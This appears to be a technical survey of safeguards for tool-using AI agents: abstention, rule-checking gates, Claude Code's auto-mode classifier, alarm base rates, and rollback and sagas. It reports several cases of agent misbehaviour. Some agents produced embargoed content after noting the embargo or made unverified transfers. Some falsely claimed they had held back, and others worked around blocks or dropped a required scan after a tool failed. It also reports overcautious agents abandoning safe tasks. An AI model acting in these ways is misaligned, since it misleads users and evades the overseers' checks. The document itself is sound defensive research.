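Agents were no more careful in tasks where an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required information. Under the threshold formula, they should have been more willing to ask when the possible loss was greater.

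In some scenarios, the reason to abstain emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures in these scenarios, the warning sign had already appeared in a tool's reply, so better searching would not have prevented the failure. Some agents mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote that a document was marked as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content.

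When agents should have abstained, their runs ended in four ways.

| Critical action or requested answer | What the agent told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | That it was refusing or needed an answer | 59.9% |
| Delivered | Nothing about holding back | 19.7% |
| Withheld | Nothing about holding back | 17.8% |
| Delivered | That it had held back | 2.6% |

Liu and colleagues call the last of these post-hoc abstention. It is rare, but a customer who is told that the agent left a ticket alone has no reason to check whether the ticket still exists. On tasks where the agent should have withheld a change, it occurred in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's runs and 8.6% of GPT-5.2's. Both models also made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. A harness could catch false claims of abstention by comparing the agent's closing message with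 its call log.

Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments, and each model attempted each task only once. Three human annotators judged 94% to 98% of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) also measures how quickly agents stop. According to Liu and colleagues, it adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests so that some tasks are impossible. In some of these tasks the request is faulty, and in others the agent has to discover that an item or a prerequisite is missing.

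Watching a model work is a much better test of whether it will stop than asking it whether it would. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which has 156 scenarios about when to ask before acting, every model stopped to ask less often when it acted than when it judged a proposed action.

Newer models may be better at admitting they don't have an answer. Signal65, a commercial testing company, asked models questions that a set of documents could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 invented an answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that admits it doesn't have an answer may still make a payment it should withhold.

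### Telling agents that they may quit

Agents may carry on partly because nobody has told them they can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with 12 models and 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. In these scenarios, the user means no harm but leaves out something the agent needs to know to act safely.

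The researchers compared three prompts. One gave the usual instructions, and another added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, needed more information about the request or the situation, or knew too little to judge the consequences. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

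Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The effects differed greatly between models, as these results for the detailed instruction show.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
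| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet, though it quit far less often and was more helpful, so a high quit rate alone is not a sign of good judgement. The instruction had no effect on the smallest Llama model, which never quit.

The instruction probably reduces helpfulness more in ordinary use than the small average loss suggests. Every scenario contained a risk, and the simulator was set up to make trouble more likely, so an agent that quit usually had some reason to. The study included no matching safe tasks, so it could not measure how often the instruction makes an agent abandon work it should finish.

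A cautious prompt can stop an agent from completing safe tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested one on 120 scenarios in which something essential was missing and 24 safe ones in which the user had supplied it. With the prompt, the number of safe tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 19 to 1, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro's number rose from 11 to 15. A developer can't tell which effect a cautious prompt will have on a model without testing it on that model.

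### Pausing for a specific reason

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an agent pause because a specific condition is missing, not because of general doubt. They describe three such conditions and a different response for when each is missing.

| Gap | In the flight task | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the call lacks required information | The customer has not given a date | Ask for the date |
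| Verification: the agent can't confirm the current state | The airline has not confirmed the cancellation | Make a limited check, then hand over if it fails |
| Authority: nobody has approved this action | The customer asked about evening flights but has not agreed to cancel | State the exact change and ask for approval |

A program runs these checks before each tool call. It confirms that the required fields are present, checks the state up to five times, and has a separate model judge whether the user has approved the action. This model reads the conversation but not the agent's reasoning, which makes it harder for one malicious message to mislead both the agent and the model.

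The table shows results with no special policy, with the cautious prompt and with the checking program, in that order.

| Model | Risky actions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% → 83% → 90% | 79% → 4% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% → 76% → 90% | 29% → 8% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 82% → 91% | 46% → 63% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 63% → 88% | 92% → 83% → 75% |

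For every model, the program blocked more risky actions than the prompt did, and for most models it also let more safe tasks through. Llama 3.1 8B was safer with the program but completed fewer tasks. There were only 24 safe tasks, so each one accounts for about four percentage points and small differences are weak evidence.

The researchers also built the scenarios around the same three gaps that the program looks for, so the program would probably do less well with other doubts. If a customer asks to fly to Portland and the agent fills in Portland, Oregon, the field is complete and the customer has approved a flight to Portland, but they may have meant Portland, Maine. A confidence estimate is more useful for ambiguities like this, while fixed checks can handle missing fields and approvals without one.

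### The cost of asking too often

Many of the questions agents ask are unnecessary. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to the user's requirements.

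On the benchmark's tasks that required information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. On tasks that required an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user had said they wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead.

Asking the user a question did not reliably improve results. *PersonaCUABench* compared cases of the same task with and without a question, and those with a question went better for four models and worse for five. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed every time. It could have checked the website before asking.

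Questions also cause delay, especially when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats that person's attention as a limited resource and considers which waiting question they should answer first. When an agent has finished all the work it can do alone but still lacks a piece of information, the best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether the agent should search again or ask.

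A queue of questions can grow quickly. If an airline employee needs three minutes to answer each question, they can answer 20 an hour. Ten agents that each ask two questions an hour take up all of that employee's time. If each agent asks three, the queue grows by ten questions every hour, and the evening seat may sell before anyone answers.

In the threshold formula, a longer wait increases c and so lowers the confidence needed to act, but there is a limit to how far that confidence should fall. Once the burden of asking outweighs the benefit of acting, stopping is better than asking if the task is in a safe state. For the action with a possible loss of 200, the agent should still be at least 95% sure before acting, however busy the staff are.

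Frequent questions may also lead people to approve requests without reading them, though studies with simulated users can't measure how often real people do this. If the person's answer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c/(B + L). With q = 0.9, the threshold for the same action drops from 0.976 to 0.876 because a less reliable answer is worth less. If the person approves everything, the agent does what it would have done without asking, and the airline also pays for the interruption.

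Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a request for approval name the specific action and its key details, so that the user doesn't click through a vague warning. They also cite research by Natali and colleagues in which pauses at moments of genuine uncertainty worked better than either full automation or full manual control. In the flight task, the agent could find the evening seat first and then ask the customer whether to exchange the morning ticket for $200 in credit and buy the evening one for $240. One question would cover both changes, and the customer could refuse without losing a flight.

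## What should happen once a rule violation is detected?

An agent can ask a customer to clarify what they want, but the customer's answer can't make a forbidden refund permissible. When a checker finds that an agent has broken a rule or is about to, the best response is usually to block that one action, tell the agent why and let it look for a permitted way to finish. Ending the task or taking away the agent's tools is harder to justify, because many alarms are false and stopping partway through a task can itself cause harm.

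### Before, during and after the action

The options depend on when the checker detects the violation.

| Time of detection | In the flight task | Options left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call runs | The model prepares a forbidden $200 refund | Block or change the call |
| During a series of calls | The agent has cancelled two of a family's four tickets when the checker finds that the fare rules forbid splitting the group | Stop the remaining calls, then deal with the two cancellations |
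| After the call has run | An audit that evening finds the refund | Report it, repair what is repairable and prevent a repeat |

A violation leaves nothing to clean up only if it is detected before the tool call runs. If it is detected partway through a series of calls, stopping at once may not be the least harmful choice. For example, if an airline's agent stops after exchanging two of a family's four morning tickets for credits, the family may be worse off than if it had given up all four seats and could rebook together. A person should therefore decide whether to undo the completed calls or finish the rest. Once a forbidden call has run, the airline can only try to reverse the change or make up for it.

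Some violations are omissions, which no check of a single call can find. If the airline requires its agent to email customers about every change, the violation only becomes clear when the agent tries to finish without sending the email. *interwhen* (2026), a framework for checking a model's work as it proceeds, extracts the required actions from the user's request and checks that the agent has completed them before the conversation ends, while there is still time to send a missing email.

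### Five possible responses

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| End the task | Prevents further violations in that task | Loses the work and may strand the customer |
| Block the action and let the agent find a permitted way | The task can still succeed, and a false alarm costs only one attempt | The agent may keep repeating the forbidden call |
| Repair the action | The task continues without another attempt | The repaired action may not be what the customer wanted |
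| Hand over to a person | A person can weigh the context and make exceptions | Slow, and people stop reading frequent alarms |
| Withdraw access to a tool | Protects other customers too | Also prevents permitted uses of the tool |

Ending the flight task after the cancellation would strand the customer, so a system that ends tasks automatically should also alert staff whenever the task is in an unsafe state.

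Repair works best when there is only one permitted version of the action. If the agent tries to charge $60 for a fare difference of $40, code can correct the amount. Replacing a forbidden refund with credit is more doubtful, because a customer who can't have the money may prefer to keep the ticket. The harness also has to report any repair to the model. Otherwise the model's history will show the original call, and the agent may promise the customer a refund that never arrives.

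Withdrawing access to a tool makes sense when violations suggest that more will follow, for example if an airline's agent has tried to issue ten forbidden refunds in an hour. Blocking each attempt may not be enough, because a checker that catches 95% of violations has a 64% chance of missing at least one in 20 independent attempts. The airline can remove the refund tool and leave the agent its search and booking tools.

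### Rule checks in fixed code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small programming language for rules of this kind. Each rule has three main parts:

- **A trigger** says when to apply the rule: before an action, when something changes in the agent's surroundings, or when the agent finishes.
- **A check** sets the conditions under which the rule takes effect.
- **An enforcement** gives the response: ask the user, have a language model re-examine the situation, carry out a substitute action, or stop.

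In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. This payment goes through, but a payment to a new colleague called Bob would wait for the user's confirmation.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, all hazardous actions by household robots and all traffic violations by autonomous vehicles. Checking the rules added only milliseconds. The results were weaker when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. About 96% of the robot actions that its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules for the vehicles prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

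Rule checks can also help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, where the booking tools allow changes that the airline's policy forbids. With a GPT-4o mini agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

The researchers added four checks, called gates, that run before any call that would change the database. Each gate compares the call and the current records with one rule. If a gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs gave nearly the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Of the 31 additional successful runs in the first set, 25 came from tasks in which a gate had rejected a call.

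The gates varied greatly in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the action. The table includes a fifth gate that they tested but left out of the main set.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 100% |
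| Rules for basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage charges must follow the policy | 42 | 2 | 5% |

Fixed code gives the same answer every time, so a badly written rule gets the same case wrong every time. The cancellation gate produced nearly all the benefit. Removing any one of the other four gates from the full set raised the success rate by three to six points, although differences that small could be chance.

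Blocking a violation doesn't ensure that the agent will recover. In one task, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five attempts. The gates also raised the success rate of a newer model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single set of runs, but they worsened its results on three tasks. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

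Gates add little when the tools already enforce the rules. The tools in *τ²-Bench*'s shop tasks do this, and adding gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, mostly because a bug in a gate blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its own refund tool should therefore put the refund rule inside the tool.

### Code or a model?

A gate can enforce a rule only when the tool call and the records contain enough information to apply it. Code can check whether a ticket is refundable, but it can't determine whether "please sort out my trip" gives the agent permission to cancel it. A language model can interpret the customer's words, but it may misread them or believe a false claim. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs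 because the gate checked the booking record. Agents without gates did so in at most one of 16 runs.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a model that answers yes or no to whether an action should run now. A program blocks the action if the model's probability for "no" reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the check stricter, so it catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions. After a block, the program can pass the task to another agent or to a person.

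A model can also write the code for a rule check, as o1 did for AgentSpec, but someone then has to confirm that the code matches the policy. *interwhen* did this in two steps. A person compared each of the 20 rules in a telephone company's policy with a formal version and found no mismatches. A proof tool then checked that the code followed the formal version. Even a perfect translation lacks any rule missing from the policy, so *interwhen* also used records from ten practice tasks to find missing rules.

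### What Claude Code does after a denial

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines both kinds of check. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program applies the user's fixed rules first, then approves most actions that only read data or edit files in the project folder. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews almost everything else in place of the user. It blocks actions such as mass-deleting stored data, changing live systems and sending sensitive data outside the company.

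Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. After a denial, the process continues as follows:

1. The action doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
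2. The user receives a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent denials, after which the agent may try it again.
3. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.
4. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes.

The user can also lift some blocks in conversation, but only by asking for the specific action. In Anthropic's example, a user authorises a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, by saying "force-push this branch" but not by saying "clean up the repo". Other rules, including the one against sending private data outside, stay in force whatever the user says.

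When Claude Code runs unattended, it has no user to turn to, so it originally ended the process once it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now keeps the action blocked and lets the agent continue. A run of false alarms therefore no longer ends a long job, but an agent can keep attempting forbidden actions with nobody watching.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases inside the company in which auto mode blocked an agent's action. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. In another, the agent needed read-only access to billing data but tried to obtain full administrative control. After each block, the agent found a safer way or consulted the user. Because these three examples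 were hand-picked, they don't show how often agents recover this well.

The classifier works in two stages. In an early test, a quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced this to 0.4%. But the second check also cleared some dangerous actions, so the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, a figure based on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

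People did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence that frequent requests make people less careful. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, also says it added an automatic reviewer because people stop reading repeated requests carefully.

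### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of an agent's steps break a rule, and a checker catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of clean steps. Over 10,000 steps, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. The checker correctly classifies 95% of violations and 95% of clean steps, but clean steps are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

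If every alarm halted the agent, 99.4% of clean 100-step tasks would stop at least once, because the chance of completing all 100 steps without an alarm is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Sending every alarm to a person would not work well either. At three minutes each, the 590 alarms would take a member of staff almost 30 hours to review, and the testers' results suggest that few people would still be reading carefully by the end.

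The response therefore has to be mild enough to apply to many clean steps. Let V be the harm from a violation that goes through, and F the harm the response does to a clean step. If the response prevents every flagged violation, it does more good than harm when 95V > 495F, which means V must be more than about 5.2 times F. The next table uses V = 100.

| Response to every alarm | Cost when the step was clean | Net benefit over 10,000 steps |
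|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent try again | 1 | 9,500 − 495 = 9,005 |
| Ask a person | 5 | 9,500 − 2,475 = 7,025 |
| End the task | 50 | 9,500 − 24,750 = −15,250 |

All three responses stop the flagged action, so the harm it would have done is not a reason to end the task as well. Ending the task helps further only if the agent is likely to attempt another violation that the checker would miss. A single alarm is weak evidence of this when five out of six alarms are false.

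Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of a violation than a single alarm. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about 1% of 100-step tasks with no violations. The real figure is probably higher, because an agent that retries a permitted action may set off the same false alarm each time. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A run of alarms is therefore a good reason to bring in a person, who can tell whether the checker is wrong or the agent is misbehaving.

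A more accurate checker reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At auto mode's early false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about a third of clean 100-step tasks would still have at least one false alarm. If 1% of actions were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of them, 68% of its alarms would be real. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the share would fall to 17%. Partly for this reason, Anthropic chose to let the agent continue after a denial, so that a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

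### When the checker is down

A checker can also fail to return a result. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open. If a gate crashes, the harness records the error and runs the call, so a bug in the gate can't block permitted work. But the rule then goes unenforced until someone reads the record and fixes the gate.

Claude Code's auto mode is fail-closed, so an action doesn't run if the classifier returns no verdict. When the check runs on Anthropic's servers, Claude Code may also stop work after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Claude Code's other checks can fail open, which lets the action run. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a setting that allows checks programmers write themselves to block the action if the check fails.

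An outage needs a different calculation from an alarm because it doesn't indicate whether any particular action breaks a rule. Suppose agents make 1,000 calls during an outage and 1% of them break a rule. Failing open lets all ten violations through, while failing closed stops them but also delays 990 permitted calls. Failing closed is better only if a violation does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. The threshold for blocking an action after an alarm is about five times.

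The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a delay would do. Delaying a refund does little harm, but delaying a stranded customer's new ticket may lose them the last seat. The harness can sometimes prevent this by confirming that the rule checker is working before the agent cancels the old ticket. If the checker fails after that, staff can approve the purchase by hand.

### Protections lost in replanning

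An agent that works around a failure may also bypass a safeguard. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential data before uploading it. The scanner is unavailable, so the agent switches to a different upload tool and sends the report without a scan. The report is uploaded as the user asked, and nothing in the result shows that it wasn't scanned.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in seven models working with files, uploads and databases in *The Detour Is the Danger*. In 50 of 496 runs with simulated tool failures, the agent dropped a required protection after the failure. It still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that measured only completion would have counted them as successes. In another experiment, agents planned an unprotected action in 68 runs after a verification tool had returned a valid negative result.

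To fix this, the researchers attach each requirement to an effect, such as an upload, instead of to a planned sequence of steps. The requirement "no upload without a successful scan of the current contents" applies to every upload tool and every plan, whereas the plan "scan, then upload" protects the report only while the agent follows it. The agent can still use a different scanner if the usual one fails.

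The ARGUS system takes the requirements from rules that the agent can't change. It also ties the evidence for each protection to a particular version of the data, so if the agent edits the report after the scan, the scan no longer counts. ARGUS checks the requirements again immediately before each action takes effect, because something may have changed since the agent made its plan.

In the flight task, "find a seat, then cancel" could become a rule that no tool may cancel the morning ticket unless the airline is holding a suitable evening seat for the customer. If the hold expired, the harness would block the cancellation until the agent found another seat.

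Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS with four models in 864 runs. Agents lost a protection in 97 runs, all of them without ARGUS. A working block should prevent every such loss, so the number of completed tasks is more informative. When tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also gave guidance on how to meet the requirement. With guidance, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while Qwen Plus gained less. The agents had the same recovery tools either way, so a rejection message is more useful if it lists what is missing and how to supply it.

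Rechecking authorisation before each action also lets a system block actions after access is withdrawn. In scripted tests on 112 actions whose authorisation had lapsed, changed or become impossible to confirm, a version of ARGUS that rechecked authorisation each time rejected all of them, while a version that relied on earlier approvals rejected none. These guarantees cover only actions that pass through ARGUS, so a developer has to connect every tool that can produce the effect being controlled.

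## How can an agent back out of half-finished work, or leave it safely?

Blocking a forbidden call doesn't undo earlier calls. If the harness stops the airline's agent after it has cancelled the morning ticket, the customer still has no flight. The agent then has to restore the earlier state, finish the task another way, or leave the work so that a person can take over without further loss. It can restore files and records fairly reliably if the harness controls them. With most other changes, it is safer for the agent to make the ones it can't undo only after every step likely to fail has succeeded.

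### Backward and forward recovery

Backward recovery returns a system to a state saved before an error, while forward recovery takes it to a new acceptable state. If the agent has cancelled the customer's morning ticket by mistake, backward recovery would reinstate it, and forward recovery would find a suitable seat on another flight.

Backward recovery restores an earlier state, so it can work even when nobody knows what went wrong. If a coding agent has broken a program, restoring yesterday's files removes the fault, along with everything else the agent has done since. But the system must have saved the old state, and it must control everything that has changed. Forward recovery repairs the current state, so it needs no saved copy, but someone has to know what is damaged and which outcomes would be acceptable. This is different from failing forward, in which the agent carries on without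 fixing the error.

Database designers ran into the limits of backward recovery long before agents existed. A database can discard a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, until the transaction commits and its changes become permanent. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* deals with transactions found to be wrong after they have committed. Standard recovery can't undo these, so a compensating transaction has to repair their effects with new changes. An agent has the same problem after almost every call that changes something, because most outside services commit each request as soon as they carry it out.

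### What a checkpoint has to cover

A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can return. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* covers methods in which the system takes checkpoints and recovers from failures automatically, without any work by the programmer. For agents this is harder, because the harness has to keep track of three things:

- the outside state, such as files, database records and bookings;
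- the agent's memory, including the conversation, its plans and its conclusions;
- the record of calls already made, with their results and any idempotency keys.

The harness should restore the outside state and the agent's memory together. It must leave the record of calls unchanged, because a payment the agent made before the restore still happened.

Existing products often restore only part of what an agent has changed. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents, has a rewind command. According to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*, the command restores the session data that ADK keeps and hides the later requests from the model, but developers have to restore any outside systems themselves.

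Claude Code's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a function that restores files but leaves the conversation as it was, so the model may continue as if its edits were still there. The function also tracks only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent edits a settings file with one of these tools and converts a data file with a shell command, a rewind restores the old settings but leaves the data converted, and the two may no longer work together.

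### Restoring only part of the state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of incomplete restoration. Its system saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. An agent that judges itself stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. It also writes notes on the failed attempt, which the system adds to the restored context.

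The researchers tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks built from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it hasn't met, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

| What the system restores | Tasks completed | Average progress through the requirements |
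|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Files and context, with notes | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Context, with notes, but not files | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Files, with notes, but not context | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Files and context, without notes | 51.2% | 69.4% |

Restoring the agent's earlier context without restoring its files was much worse than not going back at all. The files still contained changes from the attempt it had abandoned. Going back without notes was also worse than carrying on, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

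One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images.

An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted after each failure got the originals back but lost its finished repairs each time, and it hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

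Rewinding often doesn't rescue a failed run. When Zhuang and colleagues had agents retry 50 failed runs from the same point, the agents rescued 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without. MettleBench also suits rewinding, because many of its tasks include operations that their own tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test of command-line work, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, while restarting from scratch lowered it to 70.8%. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it can't reverse a request to an outside service.

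### Paying twice after a rewind

An agent that loses its record of past calls can repeat them. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a checkpoint before a payment it had already completed. The agent paid again in all ten trials, whereas agents that were never restored made no duplicate payments in ten trials.

The simulated bank could recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent had no record of the first payment and created a new number. Such a number, known as an idempotency key, prevents this mistake only if the harness keeps it outside the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures each tool call takes effect exactly once.

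One proposed design keeps a log of irreversible calls that a rewind doesn't affect. After a rewind, a small model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment again, the system would return the recorded result without contacting the bank. If the amount or recipient had changed, it would block the call and show the agent the earlier call. The researchers haven't yet tested this design, and the small model could misjudge whether two calls are the same.

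### When to go back, and what to remember

A harness also has to decide when an agent should go back, how far, and which of its conclusions to keep. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system that handles these decisions in four steps:

1. The agent can ask to go back at any time. A reviewer also checks its work every four to eight steps, and sooner if the work looks doubtful.
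2. The reviewer decides whether to continue. One failed action isn't a sufficient reason to go back, because the agent may only have missed a preparation that it can still make.
3. If the reviewer decides to go back, a selector finds the stretch of work where the mistake probably occurred. It then picks the latest checkpoint there that avoids the problem, which preserves as much good work as possible.
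4. Before restoring the checkpoint, the system updates a set of notes. They cover the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed.

The notes leave out claims about the current state. For example, "the key is in the drawer" may be useful after a rewind, but "the drawer is open" may have become false.

The same model acts as agent, reviewer and selector, so the results can't be due to a stronger helper model. Yu and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and the general-assistant tasks in GAIA. The table shows average success rates across the three benchmarks.

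| Model | Basic agent | Best existing method in the main comparison | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% (the basic agent) | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

The system beat the best existing method by 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points. In a further comparison, using Qwen3.8-27B, it beat a method that combines rollback and written reflections by only 1.75 points.

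Badly chosen rollbacks can make an agent perform worse. An older method that periodically looks for unreliable steps and goes back lowered DeepSeek-V3's average from 62.9% to 47.7%. On ScienceWorld, it went back about three times per task, while the new system did so about once. Both rollback and notes contributed to the new system's gain. With DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, the new system completed 76.8% of tasks using both, 70.5% with notes alone and 69.4% with rollback alone.

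Notes can also preserve a wrong conclusion. In one household task, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it first picked up a hand towel, which left no hand free. When it then tried to take the cloth, the simulation returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer didn't realise that the agent's hand was full, and the notes recorded that the agent couldn't interact with the cloth. After a rollback to a point before it had taken the towel, the agent took it again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

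The method works only if the harness can reset the environment. If a household or science simulation had no saved snapshot, the system restarted it and repeated the earlier actions up to the checkpoint. An airline's agent can't do this, because repeating its earlier actions would duplicate the bookings and payments.

### Sagas

Sagas are the main alternative when a system can't restore an earlier state. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed them for long database transactions, which hold data that other work needs and so make shorter jobs wait. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones, and other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the smaller transactions succeed or compensating transactions make up for the ones that succeeded.

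A saga works as follows:

1. The developer divides the task into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect completely or not at all.
2. For every step except the last, the developer defines a compensating action, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁. The last step doesn't need one, because the task is complete once it succeeds.
3. The system runs the steps in order and records each success.
4. If step Tₖ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cₖ₋₁ back to C₁.

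For example, if an agent books a hotel and a car but can't book the flight, the saga cancels the car and then the hotel. The reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. If the agent has added a child seat to the car booking, it should cancel the seat before the car.

Other people can see the effects of a saga before it finishes. Another traveller may find the hotel full because the saga has booked the last room, even if it cancels that booking ten minutes later. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this to avoid making others wait for the saga to finish.

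The flight task doesn't fit this pattern perfectly, because one of its steps has no compensating action that the agent can perform.

| Step | Compensating action | If the next step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the booking | None needed | Stop |
| 2. Find an evening seat | None needed | Stop |
| 3. Cancel the morning ticket | None available to the agent | **Carry the task forward** |
| 4. Buy the evening ticket | Ask for a refund | Keep the ticket and retry the email |
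| 5. Email the customer | Send a correction | Task complete |

After step 3, the agent can only move forward with the task. The next step, the purchase, is the most likely to fail, because someone else may buy the seat, the bank may decline the card or the ticketing system may go down.

### Holding the new seat first

The agent can avoid most of this danger by reserving what it needs before it cancels the morning ticket. It asks the airline to hold the evening seat at $240 and the customer's bank to set aside $40 without charging it. If anything goes wrong, it can release both reservations. It cancels the morning ticket only after both are in place, then uses the $200 credit and the $40 to buy the seat, and emails the customer.

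Suppose an airline's agents make 1,000 such changes, and 60 of the changes run into one of three problems. The table shows how many customers would lose their morning ticket before the agent could secure an evening one.

| Problem | Number of cases | If the agent cancels first | If the agent reserves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening seat sells | 30 | 30 | 0 |
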